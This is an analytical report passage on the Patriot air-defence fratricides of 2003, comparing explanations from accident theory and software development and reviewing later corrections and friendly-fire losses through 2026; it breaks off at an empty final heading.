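*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

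If missing a nuclear warhead is 10,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, Safeguard should fire at anything with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being a warhead. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a short-range missile through, Patriot should fire only at targets with more than a 50 per cent chance of being a missile. These numbers are invented, and it is not public whether Patriot's software kept any of Safeguard's settings, but Patriot clearly needed a much higher threshold for firing than Safeguard did.

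Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) explains that an automated system does exactly what its programmers told it to, even when a person would use common sense and do something else. A rule that sorts tracks into missiles and everything else can work well where nearly every track is obviously one or the other, but it will make more mistakes where jets dive towards runways and transponders fail.

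Before Patriot entered service in 1984, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be its normal operating mode. Studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

Upgrades from 1988 onwards also gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic mode for this in 1991. The safety of using automatic mode only for missiles depends on how reliably the system first distinguishes them from aircraft.

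Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard is more relevant to the F/A-18 than to the Tornado. Scharre states that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, as the Ministry of Defence's wording had suggested. Safeguard is also an unlikely source for Patriot's anti-radiation missile criteria, because it was built to stop nuclear warheads arriving from space.

### Warnings after the 1991 war

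After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode, based on weak evidence. Congressional auditors concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9 per cent of the reported intercepts, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Anecdotal reports also described close calls, in which classification or identification errors in automatic mode nearly led to fratricide. No public source gives their number. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wrote in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that misclassification had caused fratricides "particularly" in 2003, which could imply that some also happened in 1991. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the 1991 close calls had not resulted in fratricide.

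In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automated command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but without success. He set out his argument in a paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

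Outsiders cannot check that compliment, because the paper was not published until 2005 and the published version discusses the 2003 war. A report on work he did in 1992 and 1993 is better evidence. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) warned that operators who mostly monitor a computer may be slow to notice an abnormal situation and slow to decide how to respond. He added that the effects of these delays are often clearest during critical events. He also noted that much of Patriot's decision logic was fixed in the software, where its operators could not see it.

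These warnings fit both shootdowns, but they are about automation in general. A crew could not have learned from them that a descending jet could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Hawley himself says that specialists in his field are very good at predicting the kinds of error but very weak at predicting when or how often they will occur.

The 1994 report also proposed a remedy. Crews would choose how much to automate for each group of tracks. They might identify some tracks almost by hand, then let the computer handle the engagement. During lulls, planners would look for threats the system handled badly and write new rules for them, without waiting for the usual software development. With such a system, someone might have narrowed the anti-radiation missile criteria for Iraq or written a rule for the false missiles in Kuwait.

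Hawley was not sure the idea would work, and he never got to test it because the simulator contract ended for lack of funds. The Army institute that published his report distributed it only to a defence documents centre, so a Patriot officer would have had to look for it.

### What the tests found

Tests produced more specific warnings. A military spokesperson told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice during a joint field evaluation in March 2000. The April 2002 exercise, less than a year before the war, included "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces". The spokesperson did not say how many friendly aircraft Patriot had handled correctly, so these cases do not provide an error rate.

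Boese's article also does not explain why Patriot chose the wrong targets. Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) quotes Scharre as writing that operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. If that is right, testers had already found the kind of error that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

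There is much less evidence that anyone had found the F/A-18's problem in tests. Ding considers interference between radars relatively unpredictable and hard to uncover during development. This is a fair defence of the designers, but it does not apply to the period just before the invasion, when units in Jordan and Kuwait were already seeing false missiles. According to CBS-11 News, nobody warned coalition aircrews about the problems in Jordan.

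According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully correct the misclassification problem, and information about it did not reach operator training, Patriot tactics or the units' standing procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the computer's known mistakes, but no test checked whether they could. Such a test would have had to show crews some wrong labels and count how many they rejected.

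Early evaluations of how people worked with Patriot concentrated on its controls, its display symbols and the opinions of experienced users, and later ones were not much different. Questionnaires can reveal confusing symbols but are much less useful for finding wrong labels, because operators cannot report a mistake they never noticed. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, the most common response was to call them training issues to fix later. According to Hawley, most were never addressed.

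### Assumed and actual conditions

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software seemed a poor match for the 2003 war. The Board thought that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system that its operators trusted, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days.

Suppose Patriot displays one false missile a day, a rate invented for illustration. During a raid of 20 missiles in an hour, about 99.8 per cent of the missile symbols would be real. If nine missiles arrived over 30 days, only about 23 per cent would be. Trusting the symbols would therefore be sensible during the raid but reckless over the 30 days, even though the equipment is equally good in both cases.

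The number of missiles was only one of several differences.

| | What Patriot's design or procedures seem to have assumed | Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Heavy raids | Nine engagements in 30 days |
| Anti-radiation missiles | Any of the types found worldwide | No reported Iraqi launches at ground systems |
| Friendly aircraft | Few nearby, or reliable identification | About 41,000 sorties and a poorly performing Mode 4 |
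| Links | Voice and data contact with the battalion | Only a voice relay for the battery that shot down the Tornado |
| Codes | Mode 1 and Mode 4 both loaded | No Mode 1 codes in that battery |
| Other Patriot radars | Enough separation to avoid interference | Many batteries close together, some of them moving |
| Crews | Able to catch wrong labels | Trained to trust the labels |

The assumption about heavy raids comes directly from the Defense Science Board, and the one about crews comes from Hawley. The others are inferences from Army manuals, the British findings and the ways Patriot failed, because no public document lists the conditions in which testers had shown that the system's classification worked.

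The Army's 1997 manual allowed for isolated batteries, so losing a link did not by itself put Patriot outside its intended use. But there is no public sign that testers measured how often an isolated battery without Mode 1 codes would misclassify a friendly aircraft.

Some differences made Patriot's job easier. The Defense Science Board noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. It judged eight of the nine engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot's success at the task for which the Army had most recently adapted it may have made the other differences easier to overlook.

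The coalition's control of the air should have been the hardest difference to overlook. Coyle, the former head of operational testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were "even shooting at aircraft" given that control. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, because Patriot had labelled the aircraft that way.

Even a long series of successful tests would have given little evidence of how Patriot would perform in conditions the tests left out. Ding describes sea tests of the Navy's Aegis system in which crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the next threat. No comparable description of Patriot's tests is public.

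### Component faults, misapplied rules and false inputs

A component fault occurs when a part stops doing its job, as the Tornado's transponder probably did. A rule is misapplied when every part works and the output meets the specification, but the specification suits a different setting. A false input is data that the system treats as evidence of an object that isn't there.

An ordinary fault monitor checks for component faults, such as a part that does not respond or a signal outside its normal limits. A monitor like this in the Patriot batteries would probably have reported nothing useful in the two shootdowns.

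| | Example from 2003 | Why a fault monitor in the battery would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The Tornado's transponder | The broken part was in the aircraft |
| Misapplied rule | The Tornado's classification | The software was following its criteria |
| False input | The missile track near the F/A-18, on Hawley's account | The radar and the computer were working |

As far as the public record shows, Patriot measured the Tornado's flight path correctly and applied its classification criteria as programmed. Ding notes that people typically define a software failure as code that does not meet its requirements. By that definition, the Tornado's classification was not a software failure, which is a good reason to broaden the definition.

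The F/A-18's track was different, if Hawley is right that no missile existed. Perhaps the designers should have made the software reject pulses from other radars. Failing to do so would be a design flaw, which a monitor that checks whether equipment is working as designed would not detect.

In US Central Command's account, Patriot mistook the jet itself for a missile, which would make the F/A-18's classification another misapplied rule. The false symbols in Kuwait had shown that Patriot could go wrong in both ways. Knowing which failure happened on 2 April would help prevent a repetition, but an ordinary fault monitor would have missed either one.

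The Tornado's silent transponder undermined automated classification, IFF and the person who approved the launch, so they were not really the three separate, independent systems that Scharre describes as failing in the shootdown.

Scharre's account of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is a better comparison. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. He calls this a common-mode failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that had seemed independent.

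### No stated limit to check against

Scharre argues that to control an automated system effectively, operators must be able to predict how it will behave where they are using it, including the conditions in which it will fail. Patriot's operators would have needed a written statement of the conditions it had been validated for. This could have covered the expected threats, the amount of friendly air traffic, the data links and codes a battery needed, and the distance between radars. The software could then have checked for missing codes or a lost data link, and the battalion's staff could have checked the other conditions.

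No public source shows that either the software or the crews had any such statement, though a classified document may well contain one. But Hawley found that the Army's Patriot users either did not hear about the classification problems or did little about them. If such a statement existed, it does not seem to have changed what the crews believed about their equipment.

A general requirement for human control did not fill the gap. According to Hawley, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had ever clearly defined the term, so developers and users could claim to meet the requirement with little more than a person at the console.

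An unstated limit had already contributed to a disaster in 1991, when a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding explains that a timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a break. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a correction, but they did not make it a priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

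At Dhahran, a clock and a stated maximum running time would have been enough to warn the crew. Some of the unusual conditions in 2003, such as the amount of friendly traffic around a battery, were much harder to measure, but the missing codes and data link were as easy to detect as an excessive running time.

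## Rival explanations of why known faults remained

People in the US military knew about Mode 4's failures, Patriot's misclassifications and the false missiles in Kuwait before either shootdown. Researchers have offered four rival explanations of why these faults remained: the nature of complex systems, the units that operated Patriot, the way the Army and its contractors developed software, and gaps in control at several levels of command.

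The explanations can overlap, and Hawley drew on three of them in his 2017 paper. But each implies a different step the Army should have taken before the war.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that together make a system dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for. The second is tight coupling, meaning that the system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

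A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can usually find another teacher or put off a decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will eventually combine to defeat its safeguards. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if very rare.

Scharre applied the theory to both Patriot shootdowns. He thought the Tornado's misclassification might have been unavoidable but that better design and training could have prevented the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust. He considered the F/A-18 shootdown far more complex because it began with an unforeseen interaction between Patriot and its surroundings, possibly including other radars.

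Perrow's theory is about unforeseen combinations of failures, so it can apply even though the false missiles were already well known by 2 April. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had also happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Near Karbala, a false track appeared while the batteries were in automatic mode, their launchers were on standby and a friendly jet was close to the interceptors' path. There is no public sign that anyone had foreseen this combination.

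The standby rule was a safeguard that failed to prevent the accident, but it probably didn't cause it, because Patriot would presumably have fired at the false missile even if the launchers had been ready all along. This weakens the rule's apparent support for the theory. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident, and the rule seems to fit that description because it made an order to prepare the launchers equivalent to an order to fire.

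Perrow's theory of system accidents fits the Tornado shootdown badly. He distinguished system accidents from the much more common accidents caused by component failures, which people could have prevented. In his view, even the Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. The Tornado shootdown was probably not one either, since the battery's missing codes and Mode 4's poor record were both known.

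Scharre also used the Defense Science Board's point that even a very rare failure becomes likely over millions of encounters. Suppose each encounter between a Patriot battery and a friendly aircraft had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown. Over two million encounters, the chance of at least one shootdown would be:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000 ≈ 86%

The arithmetic is right, but it does not depend on complexity or tight coupling. It applies equally to a known fault in a simple machine, where it would be a good reason to repair the fault.

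Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agreed that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but rejected Perrow's pessimism. They argued that he had considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backup parts and procedures), which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling.

### High-reliability organisations

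Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues list four traits that these researchers identified. The organisations agree that safety and performance are both important, combine a clear chain of command with freedom to act on the spot, learn from accidents and near misses, and use backups extensively. As an example of the freedom to act, even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing.

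Hawley wrote that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. They lacked what he called "intelligent wariness", an attention to detail that helps people catch errors early. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system, and the warning from Jordan about false missiles never reached the units in Kuwait that needed it. Alpha Battery's officers held fire on the second Navy jet, which is the best evidence that wariness could have helped.

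One proposed test, which Dulac and colleagues criticise, counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Patriot units would pass easily, since they had potentially millions of encounters with friendly aircraft and shot down two. Hawley's judgement therefore has to rest on how the units behaved rather than on their record.

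The theory may also be based on organizations that were easier to make safe. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. Dulac and colleagues concluded that these systems were safe partly because they were loosely coupled, as Perrow would have predicted. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming cannot wait for better conditions before deciding.

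Ding, in *Machine Failing*, doubted that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on. This is convincing for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had no outside picture of the airspace, but less so for the F/A-18, because the command post had an unknown target on its screen and a track it could have examined.

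### The software lifecycle

Ding's own explanation starts with how the software was developed, years before the war. The US military has usually developed software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

According to *Machine Failing*, this causes accidents in three ways: designers produce confusing controls, fail to discover how soldiers will really use the system, and leave known problems in place because it is too late to fix them. As an example of the first, Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot console so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

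The third way is the most relevant to the Tornado, because testers had found the misclassification problem and it had not been corrected. Ding also quotes congressional auditors who found that, earlier in Patriot's development, the Army had gone ahead with production despite "major problems" identified in tests.

Ding's evidence includes the claim that the Defense Science Board had concluded that IFF technology "developed by Raytheon" performed poorly, but the Board's public summary only partly supports this. In it, the Board criticised "our combat identification capability embodied in the Mode IV IFF system" without naming a company. Raytheon appears only in the list of briefings, for one on Patriot's performance in the war. The speakers at the Board's session on IFF came from two Navy organisations, the National Security Agency and the Center for Naval Analyses.

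Raytheon may still have developed Patriot's IFF equipment, and the classified report may name it. But Mode 4 also depended on aircraft transponders and secret keys, which Patriot's operators and contractor did not control. In the Tornado's case, the battery's interrogator worked but the British jet's transponder probably failed, and earlier feedback from Patriot crews to Raytheon could not have fixed that transponder.

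Ding's account also does not easily explain why the faults lasted so long. Waterfall development can leave a fault in place through one round of development, but Patriot had several upgrades from 1988 onwards, each a chance to change the requirements. The basic concept may have been too expensive to revisit, as Hawley's team suggested. That is plausible for the automatic mode, but less so for the numerical limits that defined an anti-radiation missile.

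Ding treats the Patriot incidents as a single case because he expects the same development problems to explain them all, but he concedes that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18's false track best. For contrast, he describes flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. This shows that frequent feedback can make software easier to repair, but it was one mission, and the software did not have to tell jets from missiles.

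### Unenforced safety constraints

McCarthy's thesis on the Tornado follows a method devised by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who supervised the thesis and co-wrote the 2011 critique with two others. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of what it is controlling, and accidents most often happen when that picture is wrong.

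This can happen without any part breaking. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs sent a false signal as they unfolded. The software's engineers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Patriot's computer also worked as designed when it classified the Tornado.

McCarthy worked up from the battery and the aircraft to the combined headquarters in Qatar, looking for safety constraints that nobody had enforced and the mistaken beliefs behind those failures.

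| Level | What it failed to ensure | Likely mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | A second way to identify aircraft | Mode 4 would be enough |
| Battalion headquarters | Outside information and narrower missile criteria for the battery | An isolated battery could still recognise friendly aircraft |
| RAF air wing | A jet that could identify itself throughout its flight | The ground check was sufficient, and the cockpit would show any later fault |
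| Land and air commands | Coordination between aircraft and batteries | None given |
| Combined headquarters | Adequate policies on IFF checks, missile criteria and shared airspace | Ground checks were sufficient |

Most of these people relied on the same piece of equipment. The battery had no alternative to Mode 4, the battalion may have thought it didn't need one, and the air wing believed the jet's transponder was working. This shared reliance best explains how so many people could behave reasonably and still leave the Tornado unprotected.

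McCarthy explains less about why the gaps existed. He worked only from public summaries and found it unclear why liaison staff had failed to coordinate the air and land commands. His control structure stops at the headquarters in Qatar and leaves out Patriot's developers and testers and the officials responsible for fixing Mode 4. Leveson's method could include them, but McCarthy's analysis does not, so it cannot explain why they left known faults in place.

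After almost any accident, an investigator can find a constraint that someone should have enforced, so the method would be more convincing if analysts had used it before the war and identified the same gaps.

### Which explanation fits which shootdown

| Explanation | The F/A-18's false track | The Tornado's known identification weakness | What the Army should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Good fit for the combination of events, but not for the ignored warnings | Poor fit | Allow more time between a track and a launch, or give up automatic fire |
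| High-reliability organisations | Good fit for the ignored warnings | Partial fit, since the crew had little to go on | Keep experienced crews, encourage doubt and circulate reports of errors |
| Software lifecycle | Poor fit, as Ding largely concedes | Good fit for the classification, weaker for Mode 4 | Involve operators from the first designs and revise the software often |
| Unenforced constraints | Plausible, but McCarthy did not analyse it | Good fit for the gaps in the field | Make someone responsible for each safeguard and check that it works |

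The actions in the last column are mostly inferences from the theories, since Perrow never wrote a plan for Patriot.

For the F/A-18, normal accident theory best explains the night of the shootdown. But it does not explain why little changed in the weeks before, when soldiers were reporting false missiles. A high-reliability organisation would have treated each report as a near miss. For the Tornado, McCarthy's account is the most complete, because several of the gaps needed no new software. Ding's account adds an earlier part of the story.

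The theories conflict on whether to add backups. High-reliability researchers favour them, while *Accidents, Normal* cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that they can do more harm than good. The F/A-18 shootdown supports Sagan's argument, since a second battery's report made everyone more confident that a missile was real when it probably was not. The Tornado shootdown better supports the use of backups, but only ones that did not depend on the jet's transponder.

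### Evidence that would separate them

McCarthy and Ding disagree about the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. McCarthy believed that the crew could have narrowed these criteria from their consoles. If so, Ding's explanation that the design was too hard to change doesn't account for why the most important error in the Tornado's classification remained. An operator's manual for the 2003 software would probably show whether the crew could have made the change.

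The Army's and Raytheon's records of requested software changes would also help. They would support Ding if they showed that testers asked for a correction and managers refused because the design was finished, and McCarthy if they showed that everyone assumed the correction was somebody else's job. For the F/A-18, the most useful documents would be the daily reports from Kuwait of false missiles and any replies. If someone predicted in a reply that a Patriot would be launched at a false track near a friendly jet, it would be very hard to call the shootdown a normal accident.

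Testing how much wary crews mattered would require data on the batteries that did not shoot down any aircraft. *Accidents, Normal* criticises investigators for blaming conditions they find after an accident without checking whether the same conditions existed where nothing went wrong. The Army could have compared how often experienced and inexperienced crews rejected false missile tracks and how often they rejected real ones.

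The 22 coalition fire units might look like a natural comparison, because none of them shot down a friendly aircraft. But if all 62 units had been equally likely to make such a mistake, both shootdowns would still have involved American units about 42 per cent of the time:

(40 ÷ 62)² ≈ 0.42

Records of the false missiles at which crews held fire would be much more informative, because there may have been hundreds of them.

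## Corrections after 2003 and what later tests and shootdowns showed

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a battery could then engage a target only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

The new rule would probably have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had not needed permission to fire. It moved the decision from the Army's battalions to people with a wider view of the airspace, who could ask an E-3 crew about a track before approving a launch. Unlike the earlier order to keep launchers on standby, it did not depend on a tactical director remembering which mode the batteries were in. It also meant that a battery that could not reach anyone, which had previously been free to defend itself, could no longer fire at all.

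The drawback is the time it takes to get permission. Ignoring air resistance and the seconds in which the rocket burns, a ballistic missile fired to its maximum range *R* stays in the air for about:

√(2*R* ÷ *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A missile with a range of 150 kilometres flies for about 175 seconds, and doubling the range adds only about 70 seconds. If the radar finds the 150-kilometre missile halfway through its flight, the crew has less than 90 seconds to ask for permission, get an answer and launch an interceptor, which then needs time to reach the missile. Hawley thought the warning would often be too short for this, and wrote that the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight".

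The rule caused no such harm in 2003, because no more Iraqi missiles came within Patriot's reach. Patriot launched nothing else during the war, so the absence of further fratricides is little evidence of whether the rule struck the right balance. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The Air Force may not have seen enough improvement to hand the authority back, or it may have preferred to keep it.

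### Transponder checks and Mode 5

The RAF's corrections addressed a fault the Tornado's crew could not have known about. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said work was under way on both measures the head of Strike Command had requested: an IFF check with a controller after take-off and a cockpit warning in all failure modes.

The check after take-off catches a transponder that has already failed, but not one that fails over Iraq an hour later. The cockpit warning alerts the aircrew to a failure during the rest of the flight. They could then use the procedures for flying without IFF, provided somebody had also rewritten the misleading instructions.

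Neither measure changes what a Patriot crew sees when an aircraft does not reply. Britain could repair its own transponders but had no control over Patriot's missile criteria. The RAF Board therefore also asked for closer airspace coordination, and for British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did.

The United States and its NATO allies later moved from Mode 4 to Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and gives each aircraft its own identifying number. In its fuller form, a Mode 5 reply also includes the aircraft's position, which makes it easier to attach a friendly identity to the right track. This might have helped White, because Patriot had failed to match its tracks of the two Navy jets with the E-3's. Mode 5 would not have helped the Tornado if its IFF had no power, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder still sends no reply.

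### Build 6 and the fire coordination centre

The Army's main technical correction was Post-Deployment Build 6, new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems the war had exposed. Hawley, whose team assessed how soldiers performed with it, called the fixes "wide-ranging" in his 2007 report but did not list them. So it is unclear whether they included narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

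The Army tested the software together with a new fire coordination centre in the battalion command post. The centre resembled the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, it would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the vans. Hawley saw the new centre as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement.

The centre's staff needed a better picture of the airspace than the old crews had, and they still had to decide in time. The 2003 shootdowns give some reason to doubt that moving the decision to the centre would be enough. Near Karbala, the battalion's command post and two batteries all mistook a false track for a missile, so a larger staff looking at the same tracks might have made the same mistake. In Kuwait, the battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its battalion, so a centre there would not have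 received its tracks directly.

The unit chosen for the test trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Its soldiers completed the scheduled events but did not reach the performance goals. Hawley's team saw too little emphasis on air battles, standards that were too low and poor feedback after exercises.

Hawley described fratricides and the conditions that lead to them as "still all-too-frequent" during the test, but gave no counts. He named conditions including lost network connections, dropped tracks and tracks that the system had matched wrongly. Missing links and unmatched tracks had both played a part in 2003. Better training could make a crew more careful when these failures occur, but it cannot restore a link or match two tracks.

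It is hard to say how much of the result was due to the software. Hawley warned that poorly prepared soldiers would undermine any judgement of what the new software and the centre had added. The test is good evidence that the Army had not yet solved the problem, but weak evidence against either correction, because better-trained soldiers might have done well with both. Ordinary crews would probably have struggled too, though, since the Army Evaluation Center concluded that Build 6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

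The Army still sought a conditional release of the software. Hawley complained that the request mostly ignored the human performance problems and contained the usual assurances that all was well. The Army's test rules made those problems easier to ignore because they treated soldiers' performance as a matter of supporting the system rather than as part of how well it worked.

### What the Pentagon's testers still wanted

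A Pentagon test review for fiscal year 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, called for simulators that could load a whole battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It also recommended testing Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft.

Firing at target missiles could not replace such tests. On 11 November 2005 a battery fired a third interceptor because of a false signal that a launch had failed, and all three interceptors missed. Six days later a battery running Build 6 tracked its target correctly, but its interceptor missed. Neither failure had anything to do with recognising a friendly aircraft.

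Eight years later, DOT&E's *Patriot*, a review of the 2013 fiscal year by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, repeated the recommendation about exercises, which was still open. In that year's five flight tests, Patriot intercepted four ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets. The published descriptions of these tests don't mention any friendly aircraft that the crew had to recognise and avoid shooting at.

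DOT&E also repeated its recommendation to fly an anti-radiation missile target against Patriot to validate the Army's models and simulations. Ten years after Patriot misclassified a jet as such a missile, the Army had still not done this to DOT&E's satisfaction. A recommendation to launch targets unannounced, within long windows of time, also remained open. A crew that knows roughly when a target will appear gets little practice in deciding whether an unexpected symbol is real.

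Joint exercises could have measured the Tornado error without destroying anything, because Patriot can classify a jet without firing at it. Suppose a battery classifies *n* silent friendly jets and makes no mistakes. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below *f* if:

(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 passes without a mistake. That is a lot of flying for one test, but a few large exercises could provide it. The passes would have to include descents like the Tornado's, because 300 passes in level flight would give almost no evidence about the error rate for landing jets.

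DOT&E also judged training inadequate for complex engagements in the tests of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7. Before the Build 7 test, which ran from May 2012 to January 2013, the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. Build 7 performed better than Build 6.5 against some threats and worse against others, but the details are classified.

By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. It had also added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors taught with incidents like those of 2003 and showed trainees how to question the system's classifications and identifications.

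But the courses were not much longer, and most of the changes just added to old material. Soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 in tests of new software, particularly when unscripted events put them in situations they had not trained for. They may have learned to recognise a repeat of the two 2003 accidents without getting much better at spotting wrong labels in general.

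### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

More recent friendly-fire losses can show whether the same gaps exist elsewhere in American and allied forces. No good evidence links Patriot to any of the three cases since 2024.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. Central Command called it an "apparent case of friendly fire" in a statement that day, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the investigators found that the shootdown was entirely avoidable and that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to it.

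Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles within about a minute, destroying one jet and narrowly missing another. The press accounts blame the crew's misidentification of the jets and do not describe an automatic launch.

Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable that night, but its crew failed to use better information that was available. The jets came from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was operating nearby, and the watch team had not understood the plan for their return. The battery in Kuwait, by contrast, had been short of equipment that was still in transit.

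The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire situation, but commanders saw the danger too late for it to prevent the shootdown. The battle watch captain also gave no prompt order after a later call over a voice circuit to stop shooting. Unlike in White's case, a warning channel existed, but it depended on one person recognising the mistake and another acting on it quickly.

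The case is also relevant to the Army's fire coordination centre, because the Army wanted to imitate the kind of combat information centre that Gettysburg has. It does not show that such centres are a bad idea, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft their crews identify correctly. But a larger staff does not help much if everyone has the same mistaken idea of what is approaching.

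### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name the weapon. A May tally by the Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists friendly fire as the cause without naming a weapon.

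Patriots were an obvious suspect in the friendly fire incident in Kuwait because the country has them. On 5 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that the consensus pointed to a Patriot, and used the incident to warn about AI in weapons.

The evidence for a different weapon is much stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the jets, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from people familiar with the matter. Janes described the Journal's account as uncorroborated. But TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026)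 described a video that appears to show an F/A-18 shooting down an F-15E at close range, probably with a heat-seeking Sidewinder missile. The video has not been authenticated, but it fits the damage visible in earlier footage.

None of these accounts establishes whether the F-15Es' IFF was replying or whether the Kuwaiti pilot checked it. If the video is genuine, the pilot was close enough to see the American jets in a clear daytime sky. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the mistake was hard to explain and suggested a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft.

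The same former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three, and TWZ thought it highly improbable that anyone would misidentify the aircraft three times. But a single mistake could explain all three losses if the Kuwaiti pilot had decided that the whole group was Iranian, although each shot still gave the pilot another chance to look.

No source reports that the Kuwaitis ignored a warning. Heat-seeking missiles do not emit radar signals, so the American crews may not have known they were under attack until the first warhead exploded. That would have left very little time for a radio call.

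The Kuwaitis also had more reason to expect enemy aircraft than the Patriot crews did in 2003, when the Iraqi Air Force stayed on the ground. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American service members at a port. That same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft on their way to attack an air base.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

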